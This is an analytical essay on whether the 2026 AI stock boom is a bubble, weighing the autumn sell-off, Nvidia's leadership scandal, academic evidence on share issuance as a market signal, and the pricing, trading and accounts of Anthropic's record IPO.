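On balance, the optimists are right that this boom is backed by far more profit than the dotcom boom was. Their argument is weaker when they treat a low multiple of forecast profits as separate evidence that shares are cheap, because that multiple depends on the forecasts in dispute.

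### The rival explanation of the autumn fall

If AI shares fell because of a run of bad news that will pass, they could recover even without a change in the outlook for profits. Three events could support this explanation.

The first was the midterm elections on Tuesday 3 November. Democrats won control of Congress, helped by what Yardeni and Hearst called "a huge wave of voter hostility toward new data centers". Restrictions on building data centers would reduce chip orders. That Thursday, investors around the world sold AI shares, with Asian chip makers hit hardest. Technology shares worldwide fell 6.7% that week, while real estate and consumer companies rose. This looks like a shock to one industry, although energy shares fell even further as fears about the Middle East faded.

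The trouble at Nvidia began on 29 October, when the *New York Times* reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November, and its shares fell more than 11% before the market opened (Tangermann, 2026, *“Diva Down:” Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*). The company's chair then said the board did not intend to bring him back, but within days it voted unanimously to do so (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). He had been gone for 11 days. President Trump, who had called for Huang's return, said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, but he wanted Nvidia to continue investigating its compliance with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

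On 4 December Nvidia confirmed it would miss the deadline for its quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. Three days earlier its finance chief had said work on the report was well advanced. In its notice Nvidia disclosed a "material weakness" in its controls, a flaw serious enough that its accounts could contain a significant error. It blamed senior managers for setting a poor example and failing to disclose relationships, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). It also withdrew its earlier assessments of those controls and told investors not to rely on its auditor's opinion of them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). Nvidia had not missed a quarterly deadline since 2006. It said it would file within the extension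 period.

The timing suggests that these events were not the original cause. The S&P 500 peaked on 6 October, more than three weeks before the first report about Huang. By Friday 30 October, four days before the election, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had already fallen nearly 10% from its high. Investors in corporate debt had also begun to demand higher interest after Amazon and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, borrowed heavily.

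But the events clearly mattered once the fall was under way. On the day Huang returned, the S&P 500 gained nearly 5%. Nvidia alone could not have caused that, because if it made up 8% of the index, even a 20% rise in its shares would have added only 1.6%. So the news about one manager seems to have changed investors' mood about many other companies, which suggests some of the earlier selling was panic.

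### What prices would show

The best way to tell these explanations apart is to compare companies that the bad news should affect differently. A scandal at Nvidia should hurt Nvidia and, if anything, help its rival AMD. Local opposition to data centres should hurt companies that supply new ones, but owners of existing data centres might gain because computing power would be scarcer. If investors have instead lost confidence in AI profits, all of these companies should fall together, even on days with no news about Nvidia or politics. If investors have lost confidence in the whole economy, shares outside the AI industry should fall too.

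Share price falls on 4 December suggested that investors doubted AI profits. By mid-morning Nvidia was down 8.2%, AMD 9.1% and CoreWeave 12.2%, while most US shares were rising, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). Nvidia's late report doesn't easily explain AMD's fall, which fits better with the other news that day, that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets. The Straits Times reported that Oracle, which supplies computing power to AI companies, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. But one day is not much evidence, and traders often sell a whole group of shares when its largest member is in trouble.

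The next few months should provide a better test. If the events were the main cause, AI shares should recover most of their losses once Nvidia has filed its report and the new Congress's plans for data centres are clearer. If they stay low after that, and analysts begin to cut their 2027 profit forecasts, Capital Economics' explanation will look stronger. The results so far are mixed. Huang's return brought a large rebound, but on 3 December, before the news about the filing, the S&P 500 was still about 5% below its peak.

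Investors widely expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates again in December. Higher rates could complicate the test, because they lower what investors will pay for all shares. If most shares were falling, investors could learn little about AI from a weak AI sector.

### What the forecasters have to gain

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were lead underwriters of Anthropic's IPO, which gave them a reason to avoid pessimism about AI shares. Morgan Stanley's target of 8,700 dates from 16 November, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading. But there is little sign that this role changed their forecasts. Their targets are only about 1% above the average in Reuters' list, and Deutsche Bank, Jefferies and UBS's research arm all have higher targets.

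A bias shared by the large banks is more plausible. They earn fees from share sales and trading, and both tend to grow when markets rise. That could push up all their forecasts, and comparing one bank with another would not reveal it. Continuum Economics is a useful check because, like Capital Economics, it is a research firm. Its target for the end of 2027 equals JPMorgan's, so a forecaster can be optimistic without having an underwriting business. But it warned that weaker growth could send the index down to between 6,500 and 6,800.

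Deutsche Bank's strategists have an optimistic target of 9,000, but its credit team advises clients to hold less debt than usual from chip makers and new cloud companies. The bank questions whether all the demand for computing power comes from final users, and warns that capital expenditure could fall if revenue arrives too late. Innes (2026), in *Deutsche Bank's 2027 Outlook*, also noted both the promise and the danger. The strategists and the credit team can both be right, because a shareholder's gains have no limit if AI succeeds, while a lender receives only interest and can lose the whole loan.

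The pessimists have financial interests too. Capital Economics sells research, as Yardeni does. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, had a more direct stake. When he warned in July of "the beginning of the end", he had just increased his bets that AI-related shares would fall.

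## Whether the sale of new shares signals a market peak

Joe Maher's claim that the AI stock boom was in its final stages is based on sales of new shares, whereas the big banks' forecasts for 2027 depend mostly on profits. A wave of new shares might come before a fall in the market for two main reasons.

One is that managers know their own companies well and can sell shares when they think investors are paying too much. Suppose a company has 100 shares, each really worth $100, but investors will pay $150. If it sells 10 new shares, it receives $1,500, so the company is then worth $11,500, or about $104.50 for each of its 110 shares. The old shareholders have gained about $4.50 a share at the expense of the new ones. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, advises investors to watch what managers do rather than what they say, because most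 will say their shares are cheap. But Lamont notes in *Bubble Watch, Part 1* that many other things influence whether a company sells shares.

The other reason is that new shares add to supply. Investors who buy them without putting more money into the stock market overall must sell other shares to pay for them, which pushes prices down even if no manager thinks shares are overpriced.

Even a modest sale of new shares could be a warning if it suggests that well-informed managers think their company's stock is overpriced. But the added supply can't lower prices much unless the new shares are worth a lot compared with the whole US market, which UBS put at about $72 trillion in June.

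### The academic evidence

In the best-known study, *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000), Baker and Wurgler added up the new shares and new long-term debt that US companies sold each year from 1927 to 1996. They then compared the "equity share", the proportion of that total that came from shares, with the stock market's return in the following year.

The equity share averaged 21%. When it was below 14%, the market returned an average of 14% the following year, compared with an average loss of 6% when it was above 27%. The gap was wider when small companies were given the same weight as large ones, with an average gain of 27% and an average loss of 8%. The equity share predicted the next year's return better than two common measures of valuation did, and it worked in both halves of the period.

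Baker and Wurgler concluded that managers were timing the market, after considering explanations in which nobody misprices shares. A company that sells shares instead of borrowing becomes less risky, so investors might accept a lower return, but the pattern was more than 20 times too large for this to explain. Companies might also sell shares when they have a lot to invest in, and returns might be lower after heavy investment, but total corporate investment had almost no relationship with later returns.

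Butler, Grullon and Weston (2005), in *Can Managers Forecast Aggregate Market Returns?*, argued that managers could not predict market returns and that the pattern came from "pseudo-market timing". Companies tend to sell more shares after prices have risen, so in hindsight the heaviest selling comes near the market's peak, even if managers were only responding to high prices and did not foresee the fall. The bias is strongest when there are few years of data. Baker, Taliaferro and Wurgler (2004), in *Pseudo Market Timing and Predictive Regressions*, simulated this bias and found that it could explain only about 1% of the equity share's predictive power.

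That answers the objection fairly well, but other reasons for caution remain. The top quarter of a 70-year sample is only about 17 years. According to *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios*, Goyal and Welch (2008) tested many variables that researchers had used to predict the market, and nearly all did poorly on new data. Share sales can also rise without anyone misjudging prices, because the cost of selling shares changes with the state of the economy, according to *External Equity Financing Shocks, Financial Flows, and Asset Prices* (Belo, Lin and Yang, 2014).

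The study is also hard to apply to 2026 because it measured new shares as a proportion of all new shares and debt. Record share sales do not produce a high equity share if companies are borrowing even more. In June UBS expected US companies to sell between $600 billion and $750 billion of new shares over the year. Those sales would reach the 27% equity share that preceded bad years only if companies sold less than about $1.6 trillion to $2 trillion of debt. They sold roughly $2 trillion of bonds in 2024, before the largest AI companies began to borrow heavily. So 2026 may not be an extreme year by the measure with the best academic support.

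The equity share has been useful in a similar situation before. In 1996 shares looked very expensive by the usual valuation measures, but Baker and Wurgler found that the equity share was near the middle of its historical range. The market then roughly doubled before peaking in 2000.

### Capital Economics' two warnings

In March 2026 Capital Economics described high and rising share sales as a warning sign, citing the dotcom bubble and the boom in unprofitable technology companies in 2020 and 2021. According to *The hottest debate on Wall Street right now* (Ma, 2026), the firm's Jonas Goltermann pointed out in June that gross issuance had surged in 1999, 2007 and 2021, and that a bear market (a fall of at least 20%) followed each time. James Reilly repeated the warning in September and expected many more share sales soon. In November, however, Maher treated falling share sales as the warning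 sign.

Both could be right if companies sell more shares as prices rise, then cancel or shrink their offerings once investors have bought as much as they want. In that case, issuance would rise before the market peak and fall around or after it.

The dotcom boom followed this order, but issuance fell well after the market peaked, too late to be a warning. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, counts about 480 US IPOs in 1999, 380 in 2000 and 80 in 2001. The companies raised about as much money in 2000 as in 1999, even though the S&P 500 peaked in March 2000.

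Sales of shares in blank-cheque companies, which raise money first and then look for a business to buy, fell from about 300 in the first quarter of 2021 to about 60 in the second. The fall came soon after many unprofitable technology shares peaked in February, but much too early to signal the peak of the S&P 500, which rose another 21% between the end of March and its peak in January 2022. Ordinary IPOs, by contrast, stayed plentiful for most of 2021.

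In both cases, a surge in share sales came before the peak, but a fall in sales did not reliably mark it. UBS calls IPO activity a coincident indicator, meaning it rises and falls with the market. By the time Maher wrote, share prices had been falling for almost six weeks, and that alone would lead some companies to postpone share sales.

A few very large sales also distort the figures. SpaceX's IPO in June raised more than twice as much as all US IPOs in the third quarter, so almost any comparison with June would show a steep fall, even if investors were as keen as before. Anthropic's offering, due three days after Maher's note, would push the figures sharply up again.

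A surge in sales of new shares is a less reliable warning than Goltermann's three examples suggest. Baker and Wurgler also found peaks in these sales in 1983 and 1993. No bear market followed either peak, and the S&P 500 was more than 25% higher two years after each.

Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Goltermann. He found that during waves of share sales over the past three decades, the S&P 500 typically gained about 8% in three months and more than 20% in twelve, as Ma reported. The main exception was the 2008 financial crisis, when companies sold shares because they were desperate for money. The two findings are compatible because shares usually rise for most of a wave. Deutsche Bank studied whole waves, while Goltermann picked out the years just before large falls.

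Capital Economics therefore interprets share sales too flexibly. It treats a rise in sales as a sign that the boom is near its end, and a later fall as a sign that investors have lost interest. It could also call a new rise in 2027 a warning. Only a long period of low or steady sales would clearly give no signal.

But Reilly did give the sign a rough timescale of months rather than years, and the S&P 500 peaked less than four weeks after his September note, which counts in the firm's favour. If the index sets a new record in late 2027 or later, the warning will have failed.

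### Owen Lamont's $2.4 trillion

While Maher was worried that share sales were falling, Lamont was worried about how large they had become. He looks for four signs of a bubble, which he calls the "four horsemen": overvaluation, a widespread belief that prices are in a bubble, heavy share issuance and an inflow of new investors. In January he told Fortune (2026) that there was "not a bubble yet", because companies were still buying back their own shares. O'Mahony's *A $350bn Anthropic IPO doesn’t make this a bubble* reports that he had made the same argument in December 2025, when he called net issuance "arguably the single best predictor of long-term stock returns". Lamont said that Cisco and Microsoft had issued large numbers of shares before the 2000 crash, whereas only one of the five largest US companies was doing so in 2025.

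By November Lamont had changed his mind and put the chance that the US stock market was already in an AI bubble at 70%, according to *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He calculated that US companies had issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares in the year to 12 November, or 3.1% of the market's total value, whereas they had bought back a net $69 billion the year before. Lamont wrote in Acadian Asset Management's *The smart money is selling equity* that this percentage was below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021 but that Anthropic's listing would lift it above the 2021 peak.

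But SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion of the $2.4 trillion. Lamont's method counts a newly listed company at its full market value, including the shares that its founders and early investors keep. SpaceX sold a stake of less than 5% for about $75 billion. It began trading at a valuation of $1.8 trillion and was worth about $2 trillion two weeks later, according to *A 10-Year SpaceX Investor Says the $2 Trillion Price Tag...* (Ehsan, 2026). The table shows how much the total depends on this rule.

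| How SpaceX is counted | Net issuance in the year to 12 November | Share of US market value |
|---|---|---|
| At its full market value | $2.4 trillion | 3.1% |
| At the $75 billion it raised | About $267 billion | About 0.3% |
| Not at all | $192 billion | About 0.2% |

The rule makes some sense as a measure of supply, because SpaceX's existing owners will eventually be able to sell on the stock exchange. It is much less useful for measuring what well-informed owners think, since SpaceX's owners kept more than 95% of the company. Including SpaceX also makes comparisons with earlier booms misleading. Companies usually sell 15% to 20% of their shares in an IPO, so counting their full value multiplies the money raised by five to seven, compared with almost 30 for SpaceX.

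Lamont admits that the SpaceX question is "tough" and that one company is not enough to make a wave. But he says a few huge companies now dominate the market, so a wave of issuance might be concentrated in a few companies too. Without SpaceX, the market still moved clearly from net buybacks to net issuance, but the change was small for a market worth about $77 trillion. This change supports his January view that issuance was the missing sign more than it supports a jump to 70%. Another reason he gives for the jump is that long-term interest rates after inflation rose by about one percentage point during the year, which made shares look more expensive.

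A successful Anthropic IPO and hundreds of smaller IPOs, at a rate of about five a week, would help make Lamont certain that there is a bubble. He would see eager buyers for Anthropic's shares as further evidence of one, whereas Maher saw a lack of eager buyers as evidence that the bubble was ending. A successful sale could therefore strengthen the case that AI shares were overpriced but weaken the case that they were about to fall.

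Whether the second condition has been met depends on which IPOs Lamont counts. About 160 companies had announced IPOs by mid-June, or more than six a week, according to 董's *超级IPO、超级增发不断！天量融资之下，美股“核心亮点之一”已经没了*, a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Lamont was still waiting for the IPO wave in November, so he presumably doesn't count many of these.

### Selling shares to pay for data centres

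Lamont offers two explanations for why companies have turned to issuing shares. Managers may think their shares are overpriced, or their companies may need money for AI data centres. Asked which he favoured, he told Lichtenberg, "I'm not sure. Could be both."

Alphabet and Meta fit the second explanation well. Alphabet was for years the largest buyer of its own shares, but it borrowed heavily for AI and then raised $85 billion by selling shares in June. Meta also switched from buying back shares to issuing them, and announced plans to raise nearly $98 billion to fund its AI spending. According to Vincent Deluard of the financial firm StoneX, as 董 reported, companies first paid for AI out of profits, then borrowed, and now use cash, debt and new shares together.

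Lamont's figures also show that the selling is concentrated in large technology companies. The "Magnificent Seven" issued a net $276 billion in the year to November, while the whole market apart from SpaceX issued a net $192 billion, so the remaining companies together must have bought back about $84 billion more than they issued. If managers everywhere thought shares were overpriced, more of them should have been selling. The cost of data centres explains this pattern more easily, although a bubble limited to AI shares would also fit it.

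Most companies do not need to sell shares to invest. Citi's *Why the Macro Data Says AI Is Not a Bubble* (August 2026) pointed out that US companies as a whole still paid for their capital spending from their own cash flow. But that total includes thousands of companies that are not building data centres, and free cash flow at the largest AI spenders has been shrinking.

A company that needs money can borrow or sell shares, and the choice depends partly on its share price. In June the S&P 500 traded at about 25 times profits, according to 董, so a typical company gave up $4 of yearly profit for every $100 of shares it sold. Borrowing $100 at 5% would have cost $5 a year. Managers could therefore prefer to sell shares without expecting a crash. But if profits grow quickly, the company will give up far more than $4 a year, so a very optimistic manager should still prefer to borrow.

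Alphabet's and Meta's sales are therefore weak evidence that their managers expect a fall. They probably show that the companies need a lot of money and consider the share price acceptable. Whatever the motive, the sales add to the supply of shares, and investors have to find the money to buy them. TD Securities, an investment bank, told clients that if companies paid for more of their AI spending with shares, they would sell fewer bonds, which could ease the upward pressure on long-term interest rates. That could partly offset the effect of the extra shares.

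### GMO's warning and UBS's reply

Ben Inker's firm, GMO, thinks a rising supply of shares alone could bring the market down. Its letter to investors, *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break* (Inker and Pease, 2026), considers whether this could break the AI bubble even without a fall in demand for AI. According to International Business Times' *Could SpaceX And Anthropic's Record IPOs Undermine A Key Pillar* (2026), GMO estimates that the new shares could push US stocks down 15% to 20% over 30 months, depending on how quickly the owners of newly listed companies sell.

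For about two decades companies steadily reduced the supply of shares. Those in the S&P 500 bought back almost $12 trillion of their own stock, and the strategist Robert Buckland compared the effect to quantitative easing, in which a central bank supports bond prices by buying bonds. In June JPMorgan expected companies to issue a net $1.5 trillion of shares over the next two years, the most since at least the late 1990s. Goldman Sachs expected net issuance to be close to zero in 2026, after being negative every year since 2003.

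According to the Federal Reserve, US companies outside finance bought back a net $602.9 billion of shares in 2023. In the second quarter of 2026 they instead issued a net total of about $153 billion, an annual rate of $612.8 billion. SpaceX and Alphabet together raised $160 billion in June. If the Federal Reserve counted both sales in full, they account for all of that quarter's net issuance.

In June, UBS gave three reasons not to worry. First, it expected $600 billion to $750 billion of new shares in 2026, which would be a record in dollars but only about 1% of the value of US shares, slightly above the long-term average. By comparison, Baker and Wurgler calculated that new shares came to 11.6% of the market in 1929 and 2.3% in 1993. Second, UBS expected buybacks to slightly exceed new shares over the year. Third, it found no consistent relationship between IPO activity and later returns,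 nor any clear effect on the market in the weeks around the five largest US IPOs since 1990.

The comparison with the size of the market is UBS's best argument. The bank's forecast for buybacks now looks too optimistic, since Lamont found net issuance of $192 billion even without SpaceX. UBS's study of the largest IPOs also covers too short a period to test GMO's claim. Founders and early investors usually agree not to sell for the first months after an IPO, so most of the shares come onto the market later.

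Noah Weisberger of BCA Research, another firm that sells economic forecasts, studied a longer period, covering about 12,000 IPOs over 40 years. He found that the S&P 500 typically gained 8% in the twelve months after a large IPO, less than at other times. The index fell in about 20% of cases, but US shares fall in about a quarter of all years, so a large IPO is at most a mildly bad sign.

GMO's estimate requires prices to be very sensitive to supply. SpaceX and Anthropic were together worth about $3.5 trillion around the time of their listings, roughly 5% of the US market. If their owners sold every share, and other investors kept the same total amount of money in the stock market, prices would fall by about 5%. GMO forecasts a fall three or four times as large. The fall could be larger than 5% if other AI companies also list, or if falling prices persuade investors to take money out. But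 founders and early investors are unlikely to sell all their shares within 30 months.

Index funds have little choice about which shares they buy. When index providers changed their rules to add SpaceX soon after its IPO, the funds had to buy $4.3 billion of its shares, according to International Business Times' *How Hedge Funds Made Billions From Forced Buying of SpaceX Shares* (2026). The funds must sell a little of everything else to pay for such purchases. But $4.3 billion is less than 0.01% of the US market, so the effect on other shares was tiny. That effect may grow as SpaceX's owners sell more of their shares to the public.

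GMO has long been pessimistic about expensive shares. *Famed permabear warns SpaceX IPO could be laughed at in 50 years* (Altus, 2026) reports that GMO's co-founder, Jeremy Grantham, called SpaceX's offering "the craziest IPO in the history of man". UBS, like the other large banks, earns fees from share sales.

### Investors' appetite for AI shares

Maher's other evidence was that investors were becoming less willing to buy new AI shares. Bank of America's survey of fund managers, published the day after his note, gave him some support. The survey calculates an industry's "net overweight" by taking the percentage of managers who hold more of the industry than their benchmark index does and subtracting the percentage who hold less. Lichtenberg reported that technology's net overweight fell from 37% in October to 12% in November, the largest monthly drop since June 2006.

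The managers had clearly become less enthusiastic, but more of them were still overweight in technology shares than underweight. The election and the trouble at Nvidia also made November an unusual month. The survey covers professional fund managers, but individuals can buy shares too. SpaceX reserved up to 20% of its IPO for individual investors, and in June US money market funds held almost $7.9 trillion that savers could move into shares. Large cash holdings do not mean that people want to buy, but they make it harder to argue that buyers have run out of money.

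The last cut of this size came well before the market peaked. After June 2006, the S&P 500 rose for another 15 months, gaining about 23%, before a bear market began in October 2007.

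## What the Anthropic share sale showed

Three days after Maher's note, Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a higher price than it had proposed, in the largest IPO on record. The shares traded below the IPO price within a week, but by 3 December they were 46% above it.

### From the first filing to the final price

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A prospectus gives potential investors information about a company's business, accounts and risks, and a confidential filing lets the regulator review the draft before competitors can read it. Four days earlier, Anthropic had announced that private investors were investing $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

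The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October and left the price and number of shares blank. On 10 November the company proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left those terms unchanged a week later. On the evening of 18 November, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and increased the sale to 980 million shares.

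Anthropic raised both the price and the size of its IPO, which is a good sign of demand. Before an IPO, underwriters ask large investors how many shares they would buy and at what price, and a company can make both increases only if orders comfortably exceed the shares on offer. The sale brought in $81.3 billion, 26% more than the $64.35 billion it would have brought in at the top of the original range, and passed SpaceX's record of about $75 billion.

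The underwriters also used their full option to buy another 147 million shares at the offer price. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) put the final size at 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion. Nearly all the money went to the company, since existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of shares.

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC separately bought a combined $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Press reports therefore gave several totals for the sale. The $81.3 billion and $93.5 billion figures leave out these private purchases. Adding them gives $107.3 billion and $119.5 billion.

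Buyers of the public shares got little control over Anthropic. Its seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated mission against shareholders' profits.

### The first weeks of trading

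Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Other AI shares benefited only briefly. The Nasdaq Composite rose more than 1% after Anthropic began trading, but the main US indexes ended the day at seven-month lows. Nvidia and AMD led a fall in chip makers' shares, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026).

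The next day was the worst of the autumn sell-off, and Anthropic's shares fell as much as 12%, to $85.12, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026). They closed below $83 for the first time on Tuesday 24 November. Their low that week was $73.85, 11% below the offer price, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a summary of reports by CNBC and others.

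The shares recovered just as fast, gaining 11% on 27 November and almost 16% on 30 November, when they closed at $106.45. The *New York Post* reported that investors expected Anthropic to announce that its technology could break a powerful form of encryption. The papers Anthropic released were less dramatic, since existing attacks remained faster at the key lengths now in use, but the shares kept rising. They closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026).

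On 4 December, the day of the wider fall in AI shares, Anthropic's shares reached $124.17 soon after the market opened. By 9:47 a.m. they had dropped to $114.44, according to the Chinese financial news report *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (每日经济新闻, 2026). Twenty minutes later they were down 7% from the previous close, at about $112.60, still 36% above the offer price.

The price may have recovered by the end of the day. *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (商业侦探社, 2026) reported a record close, up 4.1%, which would be about $126. But that article is AI-generated, so the 3 December close is a safer figure.

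### Why a first-day gain is weak evidence

Underwriters usually price an IPO below where they expect the shares to trade. By Jay Ritter's count, the average US IPO since 1980 has risen a little under 20% on its first day, so Anthropic's 17% rise was ordinary.

One explanation for the discount is that some investors know more than others. Suppose two companies sell shares at $10, and one is worth $12 a share and the other $8. Well-informed investors order only the first. An ordinary investor who orders 100 shares of each might get 50 of the good shares but all 100 of the bad ones, gaining $100 and losing $200. To break even, that investor would have needed both companies to charge about $9.33. Without a discount, ordinary investors would eventually stop buying.

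The 1.127 billion shares sold for $83 each, and at the first day's close they were worth about $16 billion more than their buyers had paid. Anthropic might have been able to charge more, but a week later the shares were worth less than $83, so the price was not obviously too low.

The early price also reflected trading in only about 7% of the company, or 980 million shares, so a fairly small group of keen buyers could push up the value of the whole company. Sceptics had less influence because investors normally bet against a share by borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less, which is difficult when few shares are available to borrow. The research firm New Constructs had estimated in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, but investors who agreed could do little to lower the price on the first day.

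A small supply of shares can also exaggerate falls. The underwriters' option may have added to the second week's drop. Underwriters typically sell the extra 15% of shares at the start. If the price falls below the offer price, they can buy those shares back, which supports the price. Anthropic's underwriters had used their whole option by 20 November, so they no longer had that reason to buy when the price fell below $83.

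### Three values for one company

Reports valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion, $1.5 trillion and more than $2 trillion within about a day, both because the price was moving quickly and because the reports counted the shares differently.

*Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) valued Anthropic at just over $1.3 trillion when the share price was about $97, which implies about 13.4 billion shares. Constantin's figure of more than $2 trillion at $111.50 implies about 18 billion, as does the $1.5 trillion that other outlets reported at $83. The lower count probably includes only existing shares. The higher one probably adds shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees or to lenders who can exchange their loans for shares.

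The table gives the value on each count.

| Share price | Value with 13.4 billion shares | Value with 18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| $73.85, the low in the second week | $0.99 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| $83, the offer price | $1.11 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $97, the first close | $1.30 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| $111.50, the first trade | $1.49 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| $121.04, the close on 3 December | $1.62 trillion | $2.18 trillion |

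Mixing the two share counts can be misleading. Tangermann described the $1.3 trillion as far below the $2 trillion that people had expected. If the $2 trillion used the higher count, the matching figure at the first close was $1.75 trillion, and the shortfall was much smaller. The higher count is usually more useful to a buyer, because future profits will be shared among all those shares.

### Revenue and losses

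Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion. In the first half of 2026 it had an operating loss of about $690 million, meaning that the costs of running the business exceeded revenue by 4%. But its net loss, which also includes financing costs and changes in the value of what it owes, was $80.7 billion.

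About $72 billion of that net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and lets the lenders exchange the debt for 100 million shares. If the share price rises from $10 to $50, the value of those shares rises from $1 billion to $5 billion. The notes are then worth more than the company borrowed, so it may have to record a $4 billion loss, even though it has paid nobody. When the lenders take their shares, the debt disappears and the other shareholders bear the loss, because they now own a smaller part of the company.

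So the more highly investors value a company with such notes, the larger its reported loss. OpenAI's accounts have a similar gap. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, lists OpenAI's operating loss as $20.9 billion and its net loss as $60.4 billion. But OpenAI's operating loss was 1.6 times its revenue of $13.1 billion, so its day-to-day business was much further from breaking even than Anthropic's.

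The notes and the operating loss account for all but about $8 billion of Anthropic's first-half loss. That remainder was not an operating cost either, though some of it may have been paid in cash.

Tangermann cited a $42 billion loss for 2025 as evidence that Anthropic's expenses "vastly outweigh" its revenue. But running costs would have had to be about $47 billion that year to produce such a loss. That is very unlikely, because they were only about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, when the company was much larger. Most of the 2025 loss was therefore probably also an accounting charge. Stan put the loss for the first nine months of 2026 at $104 billion, much of it from what she called a one-off charge. That implies a loss of about $23 billion in the third quarter alone.

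The small operating loss, however, understates how much money Anthropic needs. By September it had committed to about $900 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. A separate agreement with SpaceX covers up to $120.5 billion of spending through 2029. Anthropic expected to spend about $70 billion in the coming year. The $117.6 billion it received from the public and private sales, before fees, would cover about 20 months at that rate if it had no revenue. After that, it will depend on fast revenue growth or more money from investors.

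Anthropic's valuation already depends on that kind of growth. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated before the public filing that a $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the pace of the first half of 2026. PitchBook also assumed that Anthropic would keep 40% to 50% of revenue after the direct costs of its service. If it kept less than 35%, PitchBook's estimate of its fair value would fall by at least 70%.

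### Judging the "key test"

Investors bought more Anthropic shares than planned, at a higher price, in one of the worst weeks of the year for AI stocks. This is strong evidence against Maher's claim that investors were losing their appetite for new AI shares at high valuations. The sale would have supported the claim if Anthropic had postponed it, accepted less than $70 a share or sold fewer shares than planned. Koopman had reported on 6 November that the first two were realistic possibilities.

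The Anthropic sale also reversed the fall in share sales that Maher had pointed to. The $93.5 billion was nearly three times what all US IPOs had raised in the third quarter.

The private purchases are less convincing evidence of demand. Most of the seven buyers make chips or rent out computing power, so they benefit when Anthropic has more money to spend on both. Google and Microsoft also help sell its models through their cloud platforms, which together with Amazon's generated about 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue. The public sale broke the record without the private purchases, but the $119.5 billion total overstates how much independent investors were willing to pay.

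The sale is much weaker evidence against the claim that the boom was in its final stages. Companies sell many shares near market peaks because buyers are still eager, and Lamont would have counted a successful sale as further evidence of a bubble. A failed sale would therefore have strengthened Capital Economics' claim more than a successful one weakened it. The firm did not become less pessimistic about the market afterwards.

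The later trading also has more than one possible explanation. Over eleven trading days the shares ranged from $73.85 to $124.17, with the high 68% above the low, although little about the business can have changed that much. This suggests that investors disagreed widely about what Anthropic was worth and that the small supply of shares made the price move more with each change of mood, but it does not show which investors were right.

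Anthropic's recovery shows that investors had not turned against every AI company. At the end of November, its shares were 28% above the offer price, while Nvidia had fallen more than 25% in its worst month since April 2022, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Some investors may have moved money from chip makers to a company that sells AI models. But Anthropic was the first large listed company devoted entirely to AI, so a lack of similar shares to buy could explain part of the gain. And if investors sold chip makers' shares to buy Anthropic's, the share sale would have added to the fall in the wider market, much as GMO feared.

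Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. He has an interest in that being true, because OpenAI plans to list in 2027.

### When existing owners may sell

Anthropic's existing owners hold far more shares than the public bought, and many can sell well before the usual wait of about six months is over. Anthropic's filing of 10 November allowed current and former employees, and directors and officers other than the founders, to sell up to 316 million shares from the first trading day, subject to conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). That equals 28% of the shares sold in the IPO, so sales by this group could have contributed to the early falls.

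Other restricted shares may become available 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus, which, counting from 18 November, would be 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. Spreading out the dates should prevent a sudden surge in supply, but most of the extra shares could still arrive within eleven weeks of the listing. Jack Selby, who runs the venture capital firm Copper Sky, warned that the later dates could contribute to a broader market correction.

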